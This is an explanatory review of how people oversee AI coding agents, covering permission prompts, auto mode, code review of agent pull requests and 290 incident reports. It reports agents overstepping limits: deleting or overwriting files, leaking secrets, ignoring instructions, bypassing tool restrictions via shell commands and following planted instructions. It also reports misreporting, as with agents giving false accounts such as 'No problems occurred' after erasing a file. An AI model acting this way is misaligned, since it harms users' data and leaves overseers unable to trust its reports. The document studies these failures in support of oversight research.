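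Dangerous requests seem to be rare. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked about 0.4% of ordinary tool calls by employees' agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to examine nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and the model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Risky actions probably make up a larger share of permission prompts than of these samples, because harnesses let agents do most reading without a prompt. Even so, a careful reviewer would approve the great majority of prompts, so the experiment in which testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention than a high overall approval rate.

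The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Wider use of allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, because these rules remove the most routine prompts and leave the more questionable ones.

The contrast with plans shows that people don't simply accept whatever Claude Code proposes, but it doesn't mean they are thirteen times as attentive to plans as to commands. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to revise it, so a developer who sends a plan back twice and then accepts it has rejected two out of three plans without seeing anything dangerous. Plans are also easier to judge because they are in plain language and arrive while the developer is still thinking about the task.

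### Actions that never reach a prompt

Approval rates don't count actions that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules covering a whole programming language, such as any Python program, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, in which case about half had such a broad rule, or only of those with a hand-written rule, in which case about a quarter did.

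By a wider count, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both users who exempted a single test command and users who turned off every prompt. A more informative figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that began with permission prompts switched off. Nothing the agent does in these sessions counts toward the approval rate.

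Anthropic published these numbers a week before auto mode became the default for many subscribers, so fewer sessions may start this way now. The company had conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, but these records suggest that many users weren't doing that.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The February autonomy study also compared new and experienced Claude Code users. It covered interactive sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. A "turn" here runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

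| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (at 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Someone who answers a prompt before every command has less reason to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing the prompt. On this view, a rise in automatic approval doesn't mean users have stopped supervising.

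The explanation is plausible, but the data allow others. A person who joined in late September had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Both rates rise with experience, but this doesn't establish that people interrupt more in the sessions where they approve everything automatically.

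When a model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. The interruptions are therefore decent evidence that users notice when work is going in the wrong direction, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a deletion, which may finish before anyone can react.

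Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. A user who has turned off every prompt may therefore still get some requests for approval, but only when the model stops to ask. Anthropic warns that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

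Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. (A model classified both the difficulty and the success.)

Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. A model classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as showing signs of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model sometimes detected human involvement where manual checks found none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so longer tasks may get less supervision even when they have more opportunities for error.

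### What the flagged sessions can't settle

None of these figures measures harm. The closest evidence in the records is a comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, in which Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Harm scores ran from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, the lowest score that counted as "serious". The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

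The result may depend on who used each mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the feature's launch on 24 March as a research preview for Team subscribers, with other plans to follow. It became generally available on 10 July. During the comparison, users or their administrators had to choose auto mode, and some people may not have had the option. If those with riskier work kept manual approval, the comparison makes auto mode look better than it is. It could also make auto mode look worse than it is, if people chose it for long and ambitious jobs with more chances to go wrong.

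The difference between the modes could also come from how sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 60 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the safety system flagged all 60. If it flagged 952 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as reported, even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, a session was more likely to be flagged when the classifier had blocked an attempt. Ruling this out would require the number of harmful sessions among *all* sessions in each mode.

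The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that approval prompts were not enough to prevent serious harm that users hadn't asked for, since such harm occurred in real sessions under manual approval.

### What developers say about their own habits

Logs record which button someone pressed but not whether they read the prompt, which researchers can ask about in a survey. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted over five weeks in August and September 2026. The developers reported how carefully they reviewed generated code and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review.

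| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other developers | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such knowledge | 20 of 46 (43%) |

Careful code reviewers were thus only slightly less likely to approve actions with little or no scrutiny, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups were also too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. The data do show that many people who read the code closely pay less attention to the commands that run while the agent writes it.

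The 61% is high partly because one type of action out of seven was enough to count. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. If a developer's answers for the seven types were independent, more than 80% of developers would count even if the share for every type were only 21%. The actual share among all respondents was 64%, so many of the same developers must have counted for several types. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in how much independence developers gave their agents. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or planning, explained only 2%.

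Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to skip close review when approving four of the most sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

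The result for people who knew about incidents seems odd, since one might expect bad news to make people cautious. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear more such stories and approve more requests. People who approve carelessly may also go on to experience incidents themselves, but a survey taken at one point in time can't determine whether the carelessness or the incidents came first.

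These developers stepped in for reasons similar to those in Anthropic's logs. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). About a third had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. Only 20% kept logs of agent actions or audited them, so most would have few records to check if they noticed damage later.

#### Who answered

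Wu and colleagues recruited participants mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and offered $6 for a valid response. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 122 for incomplete answers, duplication or failed attention checks, 251 for falling below a minimum completion time, and seven after manual inspection. One rejected response included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot. The screening probably improved the data, but it may also have removed honest people who answer quickly.

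The sample doesn't represent developers in general, since about 64% of respondents lived in the United States and 79% used Claude Code. Even if the 105 careful reviewers had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, and auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users during the survey, so respondents may have had very different numbers of prompts in mind. Wu and colleagues treat the answers as habits, not mistakes, because approving a familiar test command without close review can be sensible.

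#### Boundaries in principle and in practice

Salerno and colleagues studied individual permission decisions more closely. (The experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task was by Zhou and colleagues, whom they cite.) They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to write a survey, which 115 people completed. The questions about permissions went to 107 of them, after the researchers had left out those who had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests:

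- 48% said they read them carefully.
- 34% said they skim them.
- 21% said they approve by default.
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.

In another question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. So at least a fifth of respondents claimed close attention without saying they read requests carefully. Some may have meant that they concentrate on risky requests, since 77% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. But people also tend to overstate how careful they are, and this survey had no record of their behaviour to compare with their answers.

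In the survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never let it act with full administrator rights. Someone who holds such a view could still have granted the access through an allow rule like those in Anthropic's records. For example, a rule that permits any Python program also permits one that opens a file of passwords, unless a sandbox or another rule prevents it. The survey and the records cover different samples, so they can't show how many people have done this.

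The interviews provide reasons that the percentages don't. One participant with three hours until a deadline described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading anything. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The participant couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals or got around them. A third gave an agent access to a whole workspace for a change to one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but the user didn't want.

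Salerno and colleagues see this as a warning for anyone who wants software to learn a user's preferences from past approvals. A person who clicks "allow" forty times may be tired or in a hurry, and a system that treats those clicks as preferences could make a standing rule out of approvals the person gave without paying attention.

These respondents were also volunteers, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts, Reddit and social media, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. The percentages are evidence that each habit is common among engaged users, but they should not be taken as estimates for the whole profession.

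Vendor-funded surveys deserve even less weight. A company usually surveys its own customers or mailing list, which leaves out people who tried the product and gave up. It also writes the questions and decides which answers to publish. A firm that sells automated code review, for example, benefits if its survey finds that human reviewers can't keep up. Anthropic has a similar interest in its usage records, but those at least show what people did. Survey respondents misremember what they did and describe themselves too favorably, which adds to the bias from the vendor's interest.

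### Is human code review a bottleneck, a necessity or replaceable?

Large companies still describe people as closely involved in the code. Human developers at Google review code after AI generates it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). That figure doesn't measure review, since a developer can steer an agent without reading the final diff, and a change that needed no steering may still be reviewed carefully.

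Developers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing code. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, filtered them with a model, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI annotators then labelled passages. One had neutral instructions, one looked for ways that AI might weaken review, and one looked for ways that it might strengthen it. The researchers used these labels to build a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

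Some see review as a *bottleneck* because agents let each developer produce far more code, while the number of reviewers and their working hours stay the same. Reviewers can skim, which lets more errors through, or spend more of their time on review. Spending more time on review wears them out and leaves less time for writing code, which could erode their skills. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, which gives this view some support. Easing approval of agents' actions may add to reviewers' work. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

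Those who call human review a *necessity* argue that, besides finding errors, it is how a team learns to understand its own software and how junior developers learn from senior ones. This matters more when an agent wrote the code, because no colleague can explain why it was written that way. In the words of one collected document, "If it is not understood, it is not owned". Agent-written code also tends to look clean and professional, which can make reviewers less careful. But requiring human review doesn't guarantee understanding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

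The case for treating human review as *replaceable* is that AI reviewers respond within minutes and don't tire. Agarwal and colleagues classify the effect on code quality and security as contested. According to one document, CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, catches about 82% of planted bugs. According to another, such tools find style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load. The experiments described earlier suggest that both could be right, since models found about three quarters of known security flaws but did little better than chance on code whose errors its author had already missed.

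Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of review. If the purpose is to find defects, one can measure whether a model finds as many as a person and replace the person when it does. But even a perfect AI reviewer couldn't fully replace the person if review is also meant to keep people familiar with the software. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave people understanding less of the code, which makes their next reviews shallower. Using AI only to assist a human reviewer doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a reviewer who leaves the details to a model and concentrates on the overall design can pay close attention and still lose track of how the program works.

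The theory describes what people believe, and its links remain hypotheses. The sources over-represent enthusiastic early adopters, people writing after an accident, and companies with something to sell, and some of the documents may be AI-generated. The number of documents that make an argument therefore doesn't show how many developers agree with it or whether it is true. Agarwal and colleagues turned to theory because their analysis of GitHub data supported opposite conclusions depending on how they defined an independent review.

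Some of these practitioners propose a compromise, in which a policy sorts changes by risk, sends routine ones through automated checks and reserves human review for the rest. This should make the queue shorter than if a person had to review everything, but it works only if the policy sorts changes correctly. For example, a policy that reserves authentication code for human review would send the login limit to a person, who might think of the phone app. A policy that sorts changes by size might let the same forty lines through without human review.

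## Pull requests that agents write and who reviews them

Public repositories record who commented on a pull request, who merged it and whether someone had to fix the code later, but not whether anyone read it. Without these records, researchers would have to rely on survey answers. Most studies that use them draw on AIDev, a dataset of nearly a million pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, and focus mainly on the 33,596 in projects with more than 100 stars. Those pull requests date from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are more than a year old. Studies that share these data can't independently confirm one another's results.

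### Recognising an agent's work

Researchers look for the traces that agents leave. Copilot's cloud agent and Devin work from their own accounts, and some agents use recognisable branch names, such as those starting with `devin/`. Claude Code adds "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the message of each *commit* (a recorded set of changes; a pull request contains one or more commits). Developers can turn all these traces off in the settings (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). Visual Studio Code also changed its default for listing Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026). The number of commits that credit an agent can therefore rise or fall without any change in how much code agents write.

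Counting agents' pull requests by the signatures they leave gives only a minimum. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined about 349,000 pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. Agents had openly submitted 10,779 of them. Another 27,842 came mostly from developers' own accounts and showed signs of an agent only in individual commits. A study that checked only the account and description of each pull request would have missed 72% of this agent work, and even the combined count leaves out work that left no trace.

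Projects merged openly agent-written changes 8.4 percentage points less often than human changes of the same type, but for most types they accepted less visible agent-written changes about as often as human ones. Findings about labelled agent pull requests may therefore not hold for the less visible ones.

Some projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. Under the guidelines for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool, people who submit an agent's work should identify it in the pull request title. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), it is unclear how often contributors make these disclosures.

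Software also cannot reliably recognise unsigned agent code. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained detectors to identify which commits had carried an agent's signature. At realistic proportions of agent and human work, at most a third of the commits that a detector flagged had carried one. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent commits, so the detectors' accuracy is hard to measure. Horikawa and colleagues also describe a media player's maintainer who rejected 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code, and nothing in the record shows who was right.

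### How much work has no recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Another 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%. The share without human review was therefore 84%, though some later papers incorrectly give it as 61.4%.

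Both figures include pull requests that nobody merged, so neither measures the share of agent code that entered a project unread. Duma and colleagues also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and merged some of them without commenting.

The figures also depend heavily on the project:

| Pull requests | No recorded review | Visible human participation |
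|---|---|---|
| By agents, in projects with human pull requests in the dataset | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| By people, in the same projects | 34.5% | 30.8% |
| By agents, in all other projects | 74.4% | 10.2% |

Where the dataset allows a comparison, people took part in agents' pull requests about as often as in human ones. Most of the unreviewed work came from the other projects, some of which may have had a single developer with no colleague to ask for a review. Review rates also differed by agent. Codex opened 65% of the agent pull requests, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. The overall figure therefore largely reflects how people used Codex in the first half of 2025.

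Agarwal and colleagues analyzed only merged pull requests, from a later period, using the GitHub histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the share for human-written pull requests stayed near 14%.

In the median project, the share of agent pull requests merged without review was close to zero in every month, so the fall in the overall share must have come from a minority of projects. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent pull requests merged all of them without review, and by February 2026, 13% did. This could be because developers became more careful or because careful projects started using agents more.

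Projects also seem to choose what to review by the type of change. Among projects that merged some work without review, the unreviewed share was 69% for agents' changes to tests, 41% for restructuring and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes, it ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip review where they see little risk. But skipping review of tests may be risky, because a weak test can let later mistakes through.

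### Whether the person who started the agent counts

The 12% figure counts any human review, even if the only person involved was the one who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in merged pull requests over the whole period. These figures give each project equal weight, regardless of size.

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
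|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How much of agents' work gets independent review depends on whether the agent or the person who started it counts as the author. If the agent is the author, that person's review is independent, so the lower three rows all count and the rate is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human work. If the agent is only a tool, the person is reviewing their own work, and the rate drops to 25.4%, about half the human rate.

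Both readings are defensible because the person is independent of the code but not of the request. A developer who didn't write the login code can spot a missing line in it as well as a colleague could. But if the developer forgot about the phone app when making the request, they will probably forget it again when reading the diff, so the stricter count is the better guide for misunderstandings of the request.

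The account that submits a pull request often also merges it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that this happened with 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones, so the project's procedure often didn't require a second person. Agents didn't necessarily merge most of their own work, because some submit through a developer's account and the developer may then do the merging.

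### Whether reviewers become less careful

Reviewing more of the agents' work doesn't guarantee that a project reviews it well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

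Between the first and last tenth of reviews, reviewers also went from 1.01 to 0.79 comments on specific lines per review, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Greater leniency toward all changes doesn't explain the shift, because reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones in the same projects in January 2025, but about 10 percentage points more often by June.

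Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would have the same effect, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write and more reason to approve. The study has no measure of code quality that could distinguish between the two explanations.

Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the calendar date, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents simply improved. But half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, too few to reliably separate the effect of experience from that of time. People who review agents' work often assign it too, and they may have learned to write clearer requests. If so, their experience would have improved the code instead of dulling their attention.

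The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of a growing queue rather than slower reading, but GitHub's records don't show how long anyone spent on the code.

The results of Yu and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues are compatible, although the latter describe this study by Yu and colleagues as pointing in the opposite direction from their own. Yu and colleagues measured how people review and excluded unreviewed pull requests, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a review took place at all. The periods also barely overlap, because Yu's data end in July 2025, around the time the unreviewed share began to fall. Projects could have started to review more of their agents' work while individual reviewers examined each change less closely.

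### Reviews by other agents

Much of the recorded review comes from software. Of the agent pull requests with any review in Duma's data, 58.8% had reviews only from agents, and people wrote 28% of the comments. More than a quarter of those human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. An instruction can still contain a judgement. In the login example, "Apply the lock to the phone app too" would count as an instruction, and it would be what the change needed.

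AI review was also common for code that people submitted. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of the reviewed pull requests from agents and 52.9% of those from people. The difference was larger for review by people alone, which accounted for 8.1% of reviewed pull requests from agents and 25.2% of those from people.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared what happened to agent pull requests after each kind of review. It used only pull requests on which reviewers had commented without formally approving or requesting changes, because the AI reviewers in the data never did either.

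| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. The table only weakly supports this. People tend to comment on changes they want, so their interest may explain both the review and the merge. Twice as many of the AI-reviewed pull requests were still open, which suggests that nobody had yet decided whether to merge many of them. A high merge rate also doesn't show that reviews are good, because a good reviewer should prevent some merges and one who approved everything could have a merge rate of 100%.

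Chowdhury and colleagues also blame unhelpful comments. In 60% of the closed pull requests with only AI reviews, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with important problems. But they didn't score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as unhelpful.

A merge or rejection reveals little about the quality of an agent's code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. Only 35.7% had clearly failed, for example by breaking tests. Another 31.2% were duplicates, abandoned experiments or requests closed because of the project's procedures, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a correction. Some of that code was presumably correct as submitted, and some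 was probably merged without anyone reading it.

### Fixes after merging

Later repairs are better evidence of quality, although someone has to notice a fault before anyone can fix it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. They looked for repairs in two steps:

1. They searched for a later pull request in the same project that was labelled as a fix, arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Files that change in nearly every pull request, such as changelogs, didn't count.
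2. A language model read both pull requests and decided whether the second corrected something the first had introduced. When a researcher checked 60 of the fixes it had confirmed, 54 were right.

Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a verified one. About half of the fixes arrived within a week. In 69.6% of the verified fixes, the same agent submitted both the faulty change and the repair.

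The study compared agents with people only over the period for which it had data on both, which ended on 28 June 2025. In that period, 3.68% of merged agent changes (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones (95 of 4,063). The difference is about 13 per 1,000 merged changes.

A simple comparison like this can mislead, because agents and people may work in different projects. In Barrak's infrastructure data, projects merged 87.4% of the less visible agent pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones. But within the same project, the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower, because agents had done more of their work in projects that merge nearly everything.

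Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore compared agent and human changes within each of 218 projects and combined the results into a weighted average. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes. This is almost the same ratio as in the simple comparison, so differences between projects don't explain the gap. With so few fixes, the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.4. The method doesn't adjust for differences in the difficulty of the work within a project.

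Part of the gap may come from how the study found fixes. It looked for them among the pull requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of human pull requests. People wrote 89% of the known fixes to human changes but only 27% of the known fixes to agent changes, so the study would have missed more fixes to human code than to agent code.

#### Conflicting results on faults

Agents did better than humans on another measure, the share of commits that introduced bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones, balanced by project and period, and found that this share was smaller in the agents' pull requests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the follow-up study, because a pull request with many small commits can have a low share of faulty ones and still need a fix.

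Kraishan counted how often developers reverted (undid) the changes of five agents within 90 days. Set beside the verified fixes, these counts put the agents in a very different order:

| Author | Reverts within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fixes within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
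| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3%, over a shorter period |

Codex had the fewest reverts and the most fixes, perhaps because its users repaired faulty changes that others would have undone. The revert figures may also be inaccurate, because Kraishan searched for commits whose messages mentioned a revert and that touched the pull request's most-changed file, and some of these may have undone a different change to that file. The figures also include agent pull requests from projects outside the human comparison group. The fix rates for Claude Code and Cursor are uncertain because they are based on only 63 and 153 pull requests, respectively.

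### Security and maintenance

Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents did particularly well on passwords and other credentials (0.9% compared with 2.2%). Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5% overall, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one, so there was much more code in which a pattern could appear.

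This is decent evidence that agents didn't fill public projects with obvious security mistakes in 2025, but it provides little information about flaws that depend on how a program works. A pattern search wouldn't catch the problem with the login change, because the problem is a check missing from another part of the code.

To measure maintenance, Kraishan divided the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the size of the pull request. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. The whole difference could be due to length, since Claude Code's pull requests were nearly ten times as long. The measures also don't cover duplicated code, which can work perfectly and still require developers to make every later change twice.

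Barrak and colleagues avoided much of the problem of agent and human pull requests differing in size by pairing ones from the same project and, where possible, of similar size. They looked for signs of wasteful infrastructure, such as oversized servers or too many resources in one file. Across 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of agent pull requests and 10.3% of human ones introduced such a problem.

Agent code can still have faults after it is merged. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems it reported made the code harder to maintain. Outright bugs were less common but often severe. The study compared agents only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they cause more faults than people do.

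### Reviewed and unreviewed changes

None of these studies sets out to compare how reviewed and unreviewed agent changes later fared. Researchers could combine the review records with the later fixes, but a simple comparison might make review look harmful. Projects review agents' bug fixes far more often than agents' tests, presumably because they consider bug fixes riskier, so the reviewed changes could need more repairs even if review had prevented many faults. People also find some faults only by reading the code, so a project that reviews little may record few fixes while its faults remain. A fair test would choose at random which of a set of similar changes get reviewed, then have someone examine all of them equally closely.

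## Case reports of accidents and large projects

A pull request shows the code an agent wrote, but not what it deleted, overwrote or leaked while writing it. Most public evidence of such damage comes from accounts by the people affected.

### 290 reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. They found 205 on GitHub's issue pages, where users report problems to a product's developers. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and sorted the remaining reports into three groups:

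- 158 *incidents*, with confirmed harm
- 49 *exploits*, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack
- 83 *weaknesses*, meaning flaws without any demonstrated harm

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output. The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown, and totals can slightly exceed 100% because of rounding.

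| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Changed or overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the damage? | Inside the project 58%, elsewhere 42% |
| What did the agent do next? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with considerable effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

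Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. That share is probably higher than among accidents in general, because someone who can undo the damage with one Git command has little reason to write about it.

The agents' messages were a poor way to detect damage. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Users usually noticed the damage themselves, but the 83% figure is also too favourable because people who never notice damage can't report it. Security researchers reported the cases in which users stayed unaware, most of which involved stolen passwords or keys.

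#### The model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues also recorded who or what contributed to each of the 290 problems, often naming more than one cause. They named the harness most often, but this count includes the 83 weaknesses, some of which are complaints that a harness asked for permission too often. The last column therefore gives the possible range for the 207 incidents and exploits alone, depending on how many of the weaknesses each count includes.

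| Contributor | Share of all 290 reports | Possible share of the 207 incidents and exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 (75%) | 65–100% |
| Model | 168 (58%) | 41–81% |
| User | 105 (36%) | 11–51% |

The harness therefore contributed in at least about two thirds of the reports that described harm or a working attack. It is still unclear whether it contributed more often than the model did.

The model's most common failure was taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). In 38 reports the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 shortening the conversation had removed the instruction, as happened to the warning about the payment code in the earlier example. Instructions planted by attackers contributed to the failure in 21. Among failures of the harness, 77 reports involved shell commands that bypassed a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools.

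The causes on the user's side concern approval. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 a prompt had not shown what the command would do. One developer repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. In another case, reading the prompt would hardly have helped, because the command `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder without naming it. That folder should have contained temporary build files, but the user had interrupted an earlier command, the harness had lost track of which folder it was in, and the deletion ran in the project's main folder.

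The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the collection, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts switched off in June 2026. The reports cover many products over two years and include people who had exempted only some actions from approval, so the similar percentages are not evidence that switching off prompts adds no risk.

#### Why the reports can't give an accident rate

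These reports can't give an accident rate, because the total number of accidents and the number of runs are both unknown. The 158 incidents would represent about 1,600 accidents if users report one in ten, but about 1.6 million if they report one in 10,000. The reports also can't be used to rank products. Claude Code accounts for 97 of them and Codex for 61, but Claude Code may have had more users or a busier issue page.

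Surveys of companies have a similar problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies, 81% of whom said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, commissioned the research. Even if every answer is right, the figure is a share of companies, not of code changes. If each company made 10,000 AI-assisted changes in that time, all with the same independent risk of causing an incident, a risk of one in 6,000 per change would be enough to produce the 81%.

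Individual accounts are more useful for working out how an accident happened and which gate could have stopped it.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

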